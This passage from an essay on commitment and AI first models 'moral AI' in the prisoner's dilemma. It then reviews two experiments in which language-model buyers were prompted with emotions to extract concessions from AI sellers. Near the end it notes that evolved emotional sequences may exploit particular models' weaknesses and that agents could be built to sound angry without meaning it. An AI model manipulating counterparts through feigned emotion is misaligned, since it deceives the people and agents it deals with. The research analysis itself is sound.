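| 50% | 60% | 2.24 | 3.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.03 | 2.64 |
| 30% | 7% | 1.98 | 2.08 |
| 29% (2/7) | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At first both types usually earn more than the 2 they would get without AI, but selfish people earn the most because they can cheat every moral AI they meet. If the types with higher payoffs spread, conditional cooperators become rarer and fewer of them want moral AI. The decline stops when they make up 2/7 of the population, at which point nobody uses moral AI and everyone defects again. Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating. A population that began with 50 percent conditional cooperators ends up with 29 percent, whereas without moral AI it would have stayed at 50 percent because everyone would have earned 2.

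A selfish person can look committed only by adopting a moral AI, and then he is committed. Having a moral AI is therefore a more reliable sign of commitment than a blush or even Koliofotis's red beard. But selfish players can exploit a moral AI without mimicking it, because it cooperates with everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the useful commitment is to cooperate only with others who share it. Tennenholtz's program makes that commitment, so a selfish player can't exploit it.

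Ao and Wu also consider moral AIs that are hard to recognise or that sometimes fail. If players notice a moral AI only 80 percent of the time, it attracts fewer users, and conditional cooperators stop declining at 36 percent of the population. If everyone recognises it but its restriction fails 10 percent of the time, conditional cooperators decline to 27 percent. A slightly unreliable moral AI is more attractive to its user because others still trust it and she can occasionally defect.

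### The right to refuse

The outcome can be very different if people may refuse to play after seeing the other person's AI. Ao and Wu assume that if someone refuses, both players get a payoff between 0 and 4. In one equilibrium, everyone uses moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people adopt it, because otherwise nobody would play with them. Everyone earns 4, so selection no longer works against conditional cooperators. Refusal makes the commitment conditional, as it is in Frank's theory, where cooperators choose their partners.

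But refusal doesn't guarantee this outcome. Suppose refusing leaves both players with 1, and conditional cooperators are 20 percent of the population. In another equilibrium, conditional cooperators all use moral AIs and refuse ordinary AIs, while selfish people keep ordinary AIs and defect against each other. Conditional cooperators then earn 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, and selfish people earn 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Conditional cooperators do worse than selfish people even though, in the original model, they are too rare to use moral AIs. In every equilibrium, selfish people do at least as well as conditional cooperators.

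These predictions depend on preferences spreading according to how much the people who hold them earn. If preferences spread only through inheritance, the decline would take generations to complete, and AI would probably change long before then. The decline could happen faster if people imitated those who earned more.

### Language models told to feel angry

Some researchers have instructed artificial negotiators to show emotions. In *EvoEmo* (2025), Long, Xu and colleagues had language models bargain in 20 scenarios over new and used goods, including electronics, furniture, vehicles and housing. The buyer received a prompt such as "You feel angry" at each turn, while the seller received no emotional prompt. The researchers started with random sequences of seven emotional states, including a neutral one. They kept the sequences that led to large savings in few rounds, then recombined and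 mutated them. They tested all nine buyer-seller pairings of three models.

In all nine pairings, the evolved sequences saved buyers more than either a single fixed emotion or no emotional prompt. In a separate test, average savings rose from 11.4 percent of the asking price after one round of selection to 41.7 percent after five, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal rose from 90 to 100 percent. Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted often got better prices than buyers without an emotional prompt, but positive emotions led to more deals. Sellers based on GPT-5-mini gave way to anger and disgust, those based on DeepSeek to sadness and fear, and those based on Gemini to hardly any fixed emotion. Long and colleagues tested each strategy on the same seller they had evolved it against, so it may have exploited that model's weaknesses.

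In *Deal Me Maybe*, by contrast, angry buyers did very badly. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) gave the buyer and the seller each one of six emotional states, again including neutral, and had them negotiate over 350 products. They used five models, all now old, and ran every combination of states three times for each product. In half the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the lowest price the seller could accept, so even perfect negotiators would have reached a deal only half the time.

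| Buyer's state | Reached a deal | Rejected | Ran out of time | Average discount in deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angry | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 17.4% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 10.1% |

Sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones, but the angry buyers hardly ever accepted. Negotiations with angry buyers were also much shorter, so the difference in speed may partly reflect sellers making their largest concessions early. The prompt told angry agents to be firm as well as to show anger, but Luca and colleagues got similar results when the prompt only named the emotion.

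The two experiments give different evidence about commitment. In *EvoEmo*, selection acted on sequences of displayed emotions. Telling a buyer to feel angry may also have made it more willing to walk away, but the experiment didn't separate this from the effect of its angry words on the seller. The sellers may have responded to those words as people do in the sellers' training text. That would be persuasion rather than commitment, because a buyer with no intention of walking away could use angry words equally well.

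The angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* walked away, so the prompt changed what they did as well as how they sounded. But a useful threat makes the other side offer more and then lets the angry party accept. These buyers refused almost everything, like a responder who turns down even 3 euros out of 4. A better test would vary how angry a buyer sounds independently of which prices it will refuse. If sellers who had met many buyers conceded only to those that would have walked away, that would be evidence of commitment. If they conceded to any buyer that sounded angry, developers could sell agents that sound angry but aren't disposed to walk away.
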